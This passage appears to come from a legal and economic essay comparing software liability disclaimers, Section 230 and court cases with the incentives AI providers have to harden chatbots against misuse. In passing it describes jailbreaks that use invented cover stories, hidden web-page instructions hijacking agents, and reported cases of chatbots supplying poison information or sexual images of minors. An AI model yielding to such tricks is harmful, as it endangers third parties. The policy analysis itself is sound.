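The Supreme Court of Washington extended this reasoning to a costly defect in *M.A. Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corp.* (2000). Mortenson, a construction contractor, used Timberline's program to prepare a bid for work at a Seattle hospital. The program showed the same error message 19 times on the day Mortenson prepared the bid. Mortenson submitted it anyway, won the job and then discovered that its price was $1.95 million too low. An internal Timberline memo that surfaced during the lawsuit had been written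 about seven weeks before Mortenson ordered the software. It described a bug that appeared under four unusual conditions and said the bug did not seem major. Timberline had sent a newer version to some of the other customers who encountered the bug.

The licence limited Timberline's liability to the licence fee. Mortenson said it had never seen the licence, but the court held that using the program counted as agreement. The court also found nothing shockingly unfair about limiting commercial losses from "an innovative product such as software". A dissenting judge argued that the parties had already made their contract when Timberline's dealer signed the purchase order, so the licence was only a proposal to change it. The trial judge had said that the ruling might have been different in 1985.

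Timberline therefore risked very little by not warning every customer about a bug it knew of. Mortenson could also have taken more care by checking the figures after the first few error messages, and the liability cap left it with a strong incentive to do so.

The software industry also sought a statute. The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA) was a model law on software licences that a national body of law commissioners offered to the states. Only Virginia and Maryland adopted it, both in 2000. The coalition against it included retailers, manufacturers, financial institutions and libraries, many of which buy a lot of software. The commissioners stopped promoting the act in August 2003, according to the American Library Association's *NCCUSL Announces Decision on UCITA and Press Release* (2003). By then, four states had passed "bomb shelter" laws. Insurance Journal's *Alliance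 Hails Enactment of VT Electronic Commerce Bill* (2003) explains that these void any licence clause that would bring UCITA in from another state.

After UCITA failed, courts in other states could still enforce the disclaimers under ordinary contract law, as Washington's courts had, if the buyer had fair notice.

### Why economists blamed the incentives

A vendor deciding how much to spend on security compares the cost of extra developers, fewer features and a later release with what insecurity will cost it. Schneier (2007), in *Information Security and Externalities*, pointed out that insecurity cost the vendor patches, some bad press and perhaps a few lost sales, while customers paid for security products, consultants and cleaning up after attacks. In the model above, s (the vendor's share of the harm) was close to zero and r (its losses through reputation and sales) was small. Schneier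 objected that the network owner was paying the full cost, but he did not want vendors to pay all of it either, since the attacker, the person who wrote the attack tool and the network owner also share the blame.

Schneier thought customers could seldom punish careless vendors by buying from someone else, because a few companies dominated the market, switching was expensive, and ordinary buyers couldn't tell whether a product was secure or just well advertised.

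In *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore (2006) use George Akerlof's example of used cars to explain what happens when buyers can't judge how secure software is. A town has 50 good cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart might offer the average, $1,500, but no owner of a good car will sell at that price. Only bad cars are left, and the price falls to about $1,000. Software buyers likewise won't pay extra for security they can't see, so vendors have little reason to supply it. Many vendors were also racing to dominate a new market, and Anderson and Moore call the attitude "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational in that situation.

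Outsiders fared worse than customers. Around 2000, a typical virus used the computers it infected to attack someone else's website. Anderson and Moore cite Hal Varian's observation that a person might pay $20 to stop a virus from wiping his own disk, but not to stop it from attacking Microsoft.

Anderson and Moore's best evidence that liability matters comes from cash machines. When an American customer disputed a card transaction, the bank had to refund it or show that the customer was trying to cheat. British banks generally got away with saying that their machines were secure, so the customer must be mistaken or lying. Yet the British banks suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore attribute this to carelessness among staff, who knew that nobody would take complaints seriously.

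Two countries differ in many ways besides their rules on refunds, so this comparison is suggestive at most. It also doesn't fit the simple model well, because the British banks spent more on security than the American ones, though they apparently spent the money badly. An AI provider's safety budget could be an equally poor guide to how hard its models are to misuse.

### When making vendors pay can backfire

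Even if weak incentives caused the problem, making vendors pay for losses may not be the best solution. *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (August and Tunca, 2011) compares three policies: requiring the vendor to compensate users for losses from attacks, requiring it to pay what users spend on installing patches, and having the government set a minimum security standard.

In the model, users decide whether to install each patch, which takes time and testing. Those who don't install it make the network riskier for other users. Even diligent users can't avoid "zero-day" attacks, which exploit a flaw before the vendor has released a patch. Loss liability in the model covers these attacks.

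In the short run, when the vendor cannot change the software's security, making the vendor pay for losses does not improve social welfare (total benefit to everyone in the model minus costs). The table shows the results when the vendor can invest in security.

| Policy | Zero-day attacks unlikely | Zero-day attacks likely |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor pays for losses | Can raise both investment and welfare | Ineffective |
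| Vendor pays for patching | Paying the full cost can be best | Paying part of the cost helps if patching is cheap |
| Government standard | Can beat both kinds of liability | Worse than sharing patching costs, unless those costs are high |

*A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, a shorter summary, advises against loss liability more firmly because it usually reduces welfare. Liability sometimes leads the vendor to invest more in security, but the vendor also tends to limit its exposure through pricing. Fewer people then use the software, and those who are priced out lose its benefits.

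So liability can produce safer software and still leave people worse off overall. An AI provider could respond in the same way, by raising prices or turning away customers in risky lines of work. However, this model only covers losses to the software's own users, which excludes someone like Gates, who was not using the product.

### Security improved while the disclaimers stayed

In 2001 the worms Code Red and Nimda spread through Microsoft's products. On January 15, 2002, Bill Gates, then the company's chairman, wrote to all its employees that when they faced a choice between adding features and fixing security, "we need to choose security". Redmond Magazine's *Gates Urges Trustworthy Computing in Memo* (2002) reported that, alongside the memo, Microsoft would stop developing new operating system software for all of February, send 7,000 programmers to security training and search all the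 Windows code for flaws. The analyst Michael Cherry (2002), in *Security Coding Halt, New Hires*, reported that the Windows division did suspend work on its next server version.

Microsoft then made these efforts a permanent set of required steps, the Security Development Lifecycle, which its product teams often criticised, as a company veteran recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022). Ten years after the memo, Silicon UK's *Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing* reported that experts inside and outside the company thought Windows had become significantly harder to compromise. Few people in the field would dispute that opinion, although it is not a measurement.

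Microsoft's licences limited its liability throughout, so damages owed to customers are unlikely to explain why it improved its security. Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* attributes the change to the attacks on its software. In *Incentives for Improving Software Security*, Lipner (2024), who led the company's secure development work for many years, recalls complaints from customers and the press, and says that vendors in that position can lose business. In September 2001, the research firm Gartner advised companies hit by both the Code Red and Nimda worms to consider replacing Microsoft's web server. The Register said it had taken "years of grinding public humiliation" to get Microsoft to make one simple safety change to its email program.

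Microsoft may also have feared future liability. In January 2002 the US National Research Council suggested in a report that lawmakers consider making vendors liable, and eWeek's *Security* argued that vendors should carry most of the burden. A new law could have overridden the disclaimers in Microsoft's licences. Microsoft's reforms show that a vendor can improve security without having to pay damages, but not that it would have done so without the threat of such a law.

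Outside researchers and large buyers also put pressure on software vendors. Netscape began paying people who reported flaws in 1995, and Google and Microsoft set up their own "bug bounty" schemes in 2010 and 2013. In 2021 President Biden used the federal government's buying power, through Executive Order 14028, to demand secure development practices from suppliers. Lipner would rather build on that order than allow tort suits. He argues that even the best software contains flaws, so plaintiffs could cite almost any successful attack as proof of negligence, and an "avalanche" of lawsuits would follow. Lawfare's *Bad Code* argues instead that the difficulty of writing clean software is a reason for liability.

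Both sides can cite memory safety errors, which let an attacker read or overwrite parts of a computer's memory. Lipner reports that they still account for about 70 percent of reported vulnerabilities in major products, some 50 years after their discovery. Newer programming languages prevent them, but converting tens of millions of lines of code takes years. Lipner sees this as a hard technical problem, but someone who favours liability could answer that vendors would have started converting much sooner if they had had to pay for the damage from attacks.

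Researchers have had more success in measuring the effects of publicity:

- Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) studied how quickly vendors released patches. Once a flaw became public, a vendor that had not yet fixed it was about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.
- Telang and Wattal (2007) looked at share prices after announcements of software flaws. The vendor lost about 0.6 percent of its market value on average, and more if it had no patch ready.
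- Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used the fact that American states passed laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches in different years. Comparing states' identity theft reports from 2002 to 2009, they estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1 percent.

Publicity also has drawbacks. Anderson and Moore describe related work by Arora and colleagues in which disclosure increased the number of attacks, although reported vulnerabilities declined over time. None of these studies compares publicity with liability. They support only the narrower point that r was not zero for software vendors, even when their licences had pushed s close to zero. The 6.1 percent fall is also modest, and it concerns the companies that held the data, which often hadn't written the software.

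### Delta v. CrowdStrike

A current lawsuit tests whether a software company's liability cap can survive a very large loss. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. Delta estimates its lost revenue and extra costs at $550 million and its fuel savings at $50 million, according to Gizmodo. A CrowdStrike lawyer said the company's liability should be under $10 million, according to the Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024). On those figures, CrowdStrike would pay less than 2 percent of Delta's $500 million net loss.

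Delta sued in Georgia three months after the outage. On May 16, 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let much of the case continue:

- **Gross negligence.** This claim survived because Delta alleges that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer.
- **Computer trespass.** Delta says CrowdStrike falsely promised not to put an unauthorised "back door" into its systems.
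- **Fraud.** The judge narrowed this claim. According to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, she rejected the part about statements made before the companies signed their agreement in June 2022.
- **Product liability and consumer protection.** CRN reports that Delta had already withdrawn these claims.

The gross negligence claim matters most for the cap, because Georgia courts, like California's, generally don't let a contract excuse gross negligence. But the judge ruled only on what Delta alleged. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* notes that a Georgia judge can dismiss a complaint only if certain that no claim could succeed. It also takes the ruling as a sign that the contract will cap any damages.

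There appears to have been no decision on the cap as of December 2026, and others are still arguing over who pays for the outage. In January, a federal judge let Delta's passengers revive some of their claims against the airline (Caulder, 2026, *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*). United Airlines is fighting its cyber insurer, which says third parties have already compensated United in full (Law360, *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*).

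The cap is a weak explanation for the outage if testing on one computer would have caught the error. That test would have cost almost nothing, so even a company expecting to pay 2 percent of the damage had good reason to run it. Caps better explain why a vendor skips expensive precautions. CrowdStrike also promised more testing and gradual releases within days of the outage, long before any judge had ruled on its contract.

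Some customers don't want vendors to carry more liability. Mainiero, an executive at the hospital group Catholic Health, told Fortune (2024) that he would not demand it, because vendors might then hesitate to release updates and leave his systems less secure. An AI provider might similarly hesitate to change a filter if it were liable for what the new version let through but not for what the old one let through.

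### How far the comparison with AI holds

Software disclaimers were so effective partly because tort law gave customers few other claims. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* describes a "liability wall" around software, in which contracts disclaim everything and most tort law applies only to harm in the physical world. Mortenson and Delta both lost money, and both had accepted a vendor's terms. An AI provider has similar protection against a business customer with a financial loss, but much less against an injured bystander. At least for violent misuse, prompt carve-outs should therefore weaken AI providers' security incentives less than disclaimers weakened software vendors'.

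In another respect, AI providers face less pressure than Microsoft did. The companies that complained to Microsoft were victims of the worms, and they wanted safer software, as security researchers did. When someone misuses a chatbot, the attacker is often the customer and won't complain that the safeguards are too weak. Honest customers are more likely to notice when the chatbot refuses a reasonable request. Market pressure should work better against attacks on the customers themselves, such as hidden instructions on a web page that hijack a company's AI agent, because a business that loses money that way will want a safer model.

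Jailbreaks are also harder to fix than most software flaws. A programmer can usually correct a faulty line of code without removing anything customers want. A jailbreak exploits the model's ability to respond to almost any request in almost any wording, which is what customers pay for. If the provider blocks one false story, the user can invent another.

Software vendors can't remove every flaw either. Anderson and Moore describe a dispute over whether patching achieves much when a program has many hidden flaws, since attackers can find another. Ozment and Schechter found that people reported new flaws in the unchanged core of the OpenBSD operating system less often over several years, which suggests that fewer were left to find. AI providers can't count on a similar decline, because they replace their models so often and a new model may have weaknesses that the old one lacked. Lipner describes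 how software vendors must decide when a product is secure enough to release despite undiscovered flaws, and AI providers face the same decision. A court judging a jailbreak would have to decide whether the provider made that decision reasonably.

Providers of hosted models have a large advantage over the software vendors of 2002, who depended on customers to install patches. In eWeek's *Security Quandary*, Microsoft's Craig Mundie described his "dream" of patches that spread faster than viruses, but customers could still decline to install them. A company that runs its own chatbot can change it for everyone at once and watch for signs that the change isn't working. August and Tunca's concern about users who don't patch therefore hardly arises, and the provider can't blame a victim for using an old version. This weakens the case for leaving losses with customers.

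Publicity may put less pressure on AI providers than it did on Microsoft. The Code Red and Nimda worms were impossible to hide, whereas misuse of a chatbot usually happens in a conversation that only the user and the provider can see. Outside researchers can provide some of the missing publicity, as they did for software, but only if providers let them test the models. OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing hinders this research, and its arbitration clause can keep disputes over misuse out of the news.

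## Section 230 and the incentive to police what users supply

A software licence protects the vendor only against people who accepted it. American websites have had much broader protection since 1996, when Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. It shields a site from most civil claims over what its users post, even if the person suing has never visited the site. If Section 230 also covers what a chatbot writes in reply to a prompt, AI providers hardly need prompt carve-outs in their contracts.

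### The penalty for moderating

Congress was reacting to two New York cases. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a small media company sued the online service CompuServe, claiming that a newsletter on the service called Rumorville had defamed it. An outside firm wrote Rumorville, and CompuServe did not review it before it went online. The judge ruled for CompuServe, comparing it to a library or a newsstand, which is liable for a defamatory publication only if it knew or had reason to know the contents.

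Its competitor Prodigy lost a similar argument in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995). An anonymous user of Prodigy's "Money Talk" bulletin board had accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud. Prodigy advertised itself as a family service. It had content guidelines, software that screened posts for offensive words, and board leaders who could delete messages. The judge held that this control made Prodigy a publisher, like a newspaper, and so responsible for the posts it had missed. (Stratton Oakmont's founder and its president later pleaded guilty to fraud.)

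Suppose a message board carries 100 defamatory posts a year that nobody has complained about, and each would cost $20,000 in damages. Hiring moderators who catch 90 of them would cost $300,000.

| Rule | Yearly cost without moderators | Yearly cost with moderators |
|---|---|---|
| *Cubby* and *Stratton Oakmont* together | $0 | $500,000 |
| Liability for every post | $2 million | $500,000 |
| No liability for any post | $0 | $300,000 |

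Under the two New York decisions, a board that hires moderators pays their wages plus $200,000 in damages for the ten posts they miss. If the board were liable for every post, hiring moderators would save it money, but a board that earns less than $500,000 would do better to close.

Congress chose a rule close to the one in the last row. That rule removes the $200,000 penalty, but the board still saves $300,000 by hiring nobody. It will pay for moderators only if abuse would otherwise drive away enough advertisers and users to outweigh that saving. In the earlier model, Section 230 sets s, the share of harm the company pays for, close to zero, so almost all of the company's incentive to moderate comes from r, its losses through reputation and sales.

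### The text, and what *Zeran* added

Under Section 230(c)(1), courts may not treat an online service as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another" person or company. Section 230(c)(2) separately protects a service's good-faith decisions to restrict material it considers objectionable, which helps when users sue over removed posts. In the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026), Judge Jacqueline Nguyen recounts that Congress was worried about services that removed some offensive posts and became liable for the rest. The statute does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property claims.

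The text of Section 230 does not mention services that know about a harmful post and leave it up. The leading case on whether the statute protects them is *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). Days after the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, someone posted advertisements on AOL for T-shirts that joked about the attack, and told readers to call "Ken" at Kenneth Zeran's number in Seattle. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts, received death threats and, at one point, an abusive call about every two minutes. AOL took down the first advertisement after he complained, but more appeared.

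*Cubby* would have helped Zeran because AOL knew about the defamatory posts. But a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred his claim, because holding a distributor liable for a defamatory post still treats it as a publisher. The court reasoned that a service liable on notice would delete whatever anyone complained about, true or not, and would have an incentive not to investigate its own boards, because investigating would give it the knowledge that made it liable.

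Judges still disagree about whether *Zeran* went too far. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), a Ninth Circuit panel wrote that Congress meant to bring the traditional protection of distributors online, which would not cover services that knew about the unlawful content. The law professor Eric Goldman calls that idea "a bogus meme that will never die" in *Ninth Circuit Does More Damage to Section 230*. The Ninth Circuit has not abandoned the broad reading, and in its August 2026 opinion it repeated that Section 230 bars a claim if the underlying duty would require a service to monitor other people's content.

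### Freedom to moderate and freedom to neglect

Section 230's immunity applies whether or not a service moderates, so a site can remove harmful posts without fear of liability, but it can also save money by not moderating. Citron and Wittes (2017), in *The Internet Will Not Break*, object that even sites that solicit abuse are protected. Defenders of the immunity answer that a site with millions of posts can't judge each one, and would remove lawful speech to avoid liability.

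*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2021) examines when making a platform liable improves matters. In their model, a platform brings together users and two kinds of firm, safe and harmful. If the harmful firms can pay for the damage they do, the law should make them pay, which will keep them away without any need for platform liability. If they are judgment-proof, meaning they can't pay, platform liability becomes useful because the platform then raises its price to deter harmful firms or spends money on finding and removing them.

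Even then, it may be best for the platform to pay only part of the shortfall. Suppose, using invented figures, that a harmful seller gains $40 from using the platform, pays it $10 of that as a fee and does $60 of damage. Removing him saves society $20. A fully liable platform saves $50 by removing him, because it counts the lost fee but not the rest of his gain, so it may spend far more on detection than detection is worth. If it paid for half the damage, it would save $20, the same as society. In the full model, the best share also depends on how much competition the platform faces and on whether the victims are its customers or bystanders.

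In *The Economics of Platform Liability*, Lefouili and Madio (2022) explain that even without liability, a platform has reason to police misconduct that drives away users or advertisers. Its incentive is much weaker if the people harmed are outsiders. Stricter liability can increase policing, but it also affects prices, contract terms and the platform's choice of business model, and a large company can absorb the cost of screening more easily than a new one. In a related model of counterfeit goods by Jeon, Lefouili and Madio, liability protects the makers of original products from copies, which encourages innovation unless too many buyers leave when the cheap copies disappear.

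These results apply only partly to chatbots. Users who do serious harm are usually judgment-proof, as Hua and Spier's case for platform liability requires, and the victims are often bystanders. But the models cover only platforms that carry what others make, not companies whose own AI produces something harmful on request.

### What happened when Congress took some immunity away

In April 2018 President Trump signed a law known as FOSTA, which removed Section 230's protection against some sex trafficking claims. The law let victims bring certain federal civil suits against websites and let states prosecute the sites. It also made it a federal crime to run a website with intent to promote prostitution.

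Websites reacted before anyone sued. Craigslist closed its personal advertisements section in March 2018, after Congress passed the bill but before the president signed it. The company said that "any tool or service can be misused" and that it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. Most people who used the section were neither traffickers nor victims, but Craigslist evidently found it cheaper to drop the feature than to police it.

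The law produced little litigation at first. The US Government Accountability Office reported in June 2021 that federal prosecutors had used the new criminal provision once by that March, and that one person had unsuccessfully sought damages under FOSTA's civil remedy. Prosecutors could already use other laws, such as those on money laundering. The office also reported that sites had moved abroad and the market had scattered, making evidence harder to gather. In *Does v. Reddit* (2022), the Ninth Circuit read the exception narrowly, holding that victims must show that the website's own conduct broke the trafficking law.

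*Erased* (Blunt and Wolf, 2020) surveyed 98 sex workers online. About 72 percent reported more economic instability after FOSTA, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The sample was small and self-selected, with no comparison group. Timing is a worse problem for measuring FOSTA's effect. Five days before the law took effect, federal agents used older laws to seize Backpage, the largest site for sex work advertisements, so a study that compares the months before and after April 2018 measures the combined effect of both events.

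FOSTA is therefore poor evidence on whether liability reduces harm, but fairly good evidence that fear of liability can make a company withdraw a service. An AI provider that lost a large verdict over medical questions could likewise stop answering them, but it would give up more than Craigslist did because its customers pay for general answers.

### Is a chatbot's answer "provided by another"?

Section 230(c)(1) doesn't protect a company for what it writes itself. The statute defines an "information content provider" as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information". Partial responsibility is enough, so one text can have two creators. To be protected, an AI provider therefore can't just prove that the user's prompt helped create the output; the provider must also not have helped create it.

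Read literally, "in part" could defeat the immunity completely, because every website helps its users a little. The Ninth Circuit drew a line in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The site made people looking for a room state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and then matched them by their answers. It also gave them an empty box for comments. The court held that the site had materially contributed to the alleged housing discrimination through its compulsory questions and matching, and had no immunity for them. It kept its immunity for the comments box, even though some users wrote discriminatory things there. (Roommates.com won in the end, because the court later decided that housing discrimination law doesn't cover the choice of a roommate.)

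Users supply the text in a prompt field, as they do in a comments box, but they don't supply the output. According to James Gates, his wife typed the questions and the cover story, but ChatGPT provided the information about the poison.

Two decisions from March 24, 2026 show how a court might apply the test to generated text. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court in San Francisco issued both, in suits over fraudulent investment advertisements on Facebook. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the victims alleged that the scammers had used Meta's generative AI tool to write and illustrate the advertisements. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements. Seeborg let *Bouck* past the Section 230 defence and dismissed *Suddeth* (Goldman, 2026, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*).

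The *Bouck* ruling relies partly on an experiment in which a Reuters journalist asked Meta's tool for an advertisement about "making 10% weekly returns". The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces the passage. The tool produced the requested advertisement and added new lines, including one offering people living paycheck to paycheck a "proven system" for steady weekly income. Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have written this without the scammers' inspiration, "but that language is still the creation of Meta".

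Of these rulings, this one comes closest to answering the question about prompts, and it favours plaintiffs, but it is only one trial judge's view of unproven allegations about an advertising tool. Seeborg still dismissed the victims' suit in June because, if Meta helped to make false statements that sold shares, federal securities law barred their state claims.

Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) argue in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that Section 230 immunity should depend on how an AI system produces its output. They distinguish models that compose freely from what they learned in training, models that only quote existing sources, models that retrieve documents before answering, and models further trained on human feedback. A system that only quotes resembles a search engine and has the best claim to immunity, while one that composes new sentences has a much weaker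 claim. They oppose both blanket immunity and broad liability, and urge courts to consider which designs each rule would encourage.

That warning matters because a rule that favours quotation wouldn't necessarily make models safer. It would reduce invented accusations, since the system could repeat only what someone had published, but a quoted recipe for a poison is just as dangerous as one the model writes itself.

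### The case for immunity

Supporters of immunity point out that a chatbot writes nothing until someone types a prompt. Search engines also assemble text automatically, in snippets and suggested queries, and courts have often protected them. *Defamation by chatbot* (Baughman, 2026) discusses the argument that a model's output is a remix of third-party content, since much of what the model learned came from other people's writing. But a person who writes an essay using library books is still its author, and nobody else had supplied the false accusation that ChatGPT made against the radio host Mark Walters.

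Reason raises the possibility that the chatbot could count as the other "information content provider". Google's parent company trained the Gemini assistant and set limits on it, but can't predict each reply. However, the statute's definition covers a "person or entity", and a model is software that a company runs. The law professor Eugene Volokh also objects that immunity for AI libel would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone". If the company were immune, a person whom a chatbot defamed in answer to an innocent question would have nobody to sue, whereas someone defamed on Facebook can sue the user who wrote the post.

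Supporters of immunity have a stronger case when the user deliberately gets past the safeguards, a situation the law professor Jess Miers stresses, according to Reason. If someone tricks a chatbot into repeating a libel word for word, the words are his and the provider has a good claim to immunity. But in most jailbreaks that lead to physical harm, the attacker wants something he doesn't have, such as working instructions, and the model provides it. His trick is strong evidence of bad intent and may support the misuse defence, but it doesn't make him the author of the instructions.

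Supporters of immunity for AI providers argue, as the court did in *Zeran*, that a company that fears lawsuits will suppress lawful and useful material. That risk is a reason to limit liability, as negligence law does, but not to remove it. The *Zeran* court was also considering a service that could only delete posts after strangers had written them, whereas an AI provider can retrain the model that generates the text.

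Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230, oppose extending it to chatbots. Cox, a former congressman, told the Washington Post in 2023 that when ChatGPT creates illegal content, "Section 230 will not be a defense", according to Reason. Brown Political Review's *Section 230 Is Not Fit for AI* notes that Wyden agreed. Courts give little weight to what legislators say decades after a vote, so Cox's reasoning matters more than his authorship. He relies on the same words about creating and developing content that the court used to decide *Roommates.com*.

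### A carve-out that would bind everyone

If courts held that prompted output comes from the user, Section 230 would act as a statutory carve-out for prompts. It would reach further than any contract term OpenAI could write, because it would bind third parties such as Gates. It would also defeat claims by children and by the families of people who have died, regardless of California law on releases, and override state tort law on gross negligence.

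In the earlier numerical example, standard terms cut the provider's share of the harm to 0.24, and most of what remained was harm to third parties. Immunity from every claim would cut that share to zero. A provider with no reputation to lose would then spend nothing on hardening. A provider that lost 26 cents in sales and goodwill for each dollar of harm would spend $9.6 million, down from $16.1 million under standard terms, and the harm would rise from $20 million to $38.5 million.

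Even if Section 230 protected AI providers, copyright holders could still sue, because the statute exempts intellectual property claims. Providers would then have a legal reason to filter song lyrics, but only criminal law would give them one to filter advice on poisons. The Raine family already alleges a disparity of that kind at OpenAI, and immunity would make it profitable. Business customers could probably still enforce specific promises in their contracts, since the provider would be liable for breaking its promise rather than for publishing content.

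Uncertainty about immunity may itself cause harm. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring's advice to online platforms, surveys the rulings so far. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a court held that a site keeps its protection when it uses AI to moderate posts, while *Bouck* and a similar case went against platforms whose AI writes or improves posts. The firm therefore advises platforms that want the best claim to immunity to avoid "prompt design, rewrites, and defaults steering outputs based on their content". It also advises them to document their guardrails against hallucinations.

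Refusal training steers outputs according to their content. A provider that took the advice literally would therefore harden its model less in order to look more like a neutral conduit. It would be back in Prodigy's position, where trying to make the service safer increased its legal exposure. Courts can avoid this by following *Roommates.com* closely. The test in that case is whether the service contributed to the illegality, and training a model to refuse poison requests contributes nothing to a poisoning. A clear ruling that Section 230 never covers generated answers would also remove the incentive to harden less, since providers would have no immunity to protect.

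Section 230(c)(2) may already protect AI providers that block answers. It covers good-faith restrictions on "material" and doesn't say that another person must have supplied it. On that reading, a provider could block an answer without fear of a suit from the customer, and could still be liable for dangerous answers it lets through. The protection and the liability would both push the provider towards hardening, though the protection's practical benefit is small because few customers sue over a refusal.

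### How AI companies have used the defence

For a long time, AI companies mostly didn't invoke Section 230. When a senator asked Sam Altman about it in May 2023, he appeared to distance AI companies from it, according to Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*. Justice Neil Gorsuch had suggested at a Supreme Court hearing that year that the statute might not cover AI output. OpenAI didn't invoke it in Walters's defamation suit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* attributes this to caution, since OpenAI could win on ordinary defamation law without risking a bad precedent. Character.AI hadn't raised it either in the suit over a Florida teenager's suicide, a researcher who worked on the case told Fortune (2025).

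OpenAI changed course in the Raine case. In its November 2025 answer, it argues, among other defences, that Section 230 bars the family's claims, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. Pressing the defence to a decision could be much riskier than listing it, because a loss would be quoted in every later case. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) calls it "highly unlikely" that the defence will succeed in the coordinated ChatGPT cases.

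The widow in the Florida State University case also expected a Section 230 defence and argued against it in her complaint, according to News4JAX's *Family sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped Florida State shooter plan attack* (2026). OpenAI later moved to dismiss three suits over the shooting on other grounds, arguing that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

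OpenAI could use Section 230 more narrowly, against her allegation that it failed to flag the gunman's conversations for human review. His messages, unlike the model's replies, are certainly information from someone else, and Section 230 bars duties to monitor such information. Her lawyers can answer that OpenAI never published those messages, so she isn't treating it as their publisher.

Three Tennessee teenagers are suing xAI, alleging that its chatbot Grok turned photographs of them into child sexual abuse material. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, expects the case to test Section 230. The users supplied both the photographs and the request, which is about as much as a user can contribute. But under *Roommates.com*, a court would ask who added the illegal element, and the teenagers can argue that Grok did, because the photographs were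 innocent until it altered them.

In August 2026, Crowell & Moring still described the treatment of generative AI output as an issue of first impression, meaning no court had settled it.

### The 2026 social media rulings

Plaintiffs have meanwhile found a way around Section 230 by suing over a service's design rather than its content, an approach that would matter even if Section 230 did cover chatbot output. A young woman known in court as K.G.M. claimed that features of Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. In November 2025, Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court (2025) refused to throw the case out. Meta argued that "infinite scroll", which keeps loading new posts, only led K.G.M. to content that other people had made. Kuhl replied that a feature can cause harm itself, and that a company isn't immune merely because the injury would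 not have happened without third-party content.

In March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million. On June 9 Kuhl denied the companies a new trial and again rejected their Section 230 argument, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). The sum is trivial for either company, but thousands of similar suits are pending, and a thousand such verdicts would cost $6 billion.

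The verdict for K.G.M. suggests that social media companies can have an incentive to make their products less addictive even without strict product liability, although SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that they would have "no incentive" without it. The jury never considered product liability because Judge Kuhl had ruled that the platforms were services, partly because they are intangible. That reasoning would help OpenAI keep strict liability out of the ChatGPT cases, but K.G.M. won on negligence alone.

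Chatbot plaintiffs can copy the approach by suing over a missing filter or a model's tendency to flatter, but they may find it harder to separate design from content. Infinite scroll works the same way whatever the posts contain, while a plaintiff who sues over a missing filter for answers about poison is complaining that particular answers got through. If a court ever held that the answers belonged to the user, OpenAI would argue that such a claim was about content.

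On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled that Meta must wait for a final judgment before appealing the partial loss of its Section 230 argument at an early stage of the federal addiction cases. Nguyen's opinion holds that the statute is a defence to liability and gives no right to avoid a trial. The court didn't decide whether Section 230 covers the claims. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) notes that the only other federal appeals court to consider the point had agreed, and that Meta has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case.

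Some of Section 230's defenders see early dismissal of lawsuits as its whole benefit. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*, values the statute for ending bad cases at the first opportunity. EFF's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) predicts that services will now remove lawful posts or filter them in advance, and that small services will suffer most because they can't afford a long case, even one they would eventually win.

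A longer case also means discovery, in which the company must hand over internal documents. For an AI provider, those could include safety tests it ran and ignored. Even a provider that expected to win under Section 230 would therefore have some reason to act on its test results. The ruling governs appeals in federal court, while the coordinated ChatGPT cases are in a California state court with its own rules.

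False claims about safety are another risk. In July 2026, the federal judge in the addiction cases ruled that four states could present evidence that Meta had lied about its moderation, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects Meta's bid to shield moderation claims under Section 230* (2026). A company's statements about its own safeguards are its own speech, so Section 230 would probably do little to protect OpenAI from the eight states suing it for deception.

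## Why monitoring outputs is rewarded differently from hardening the model

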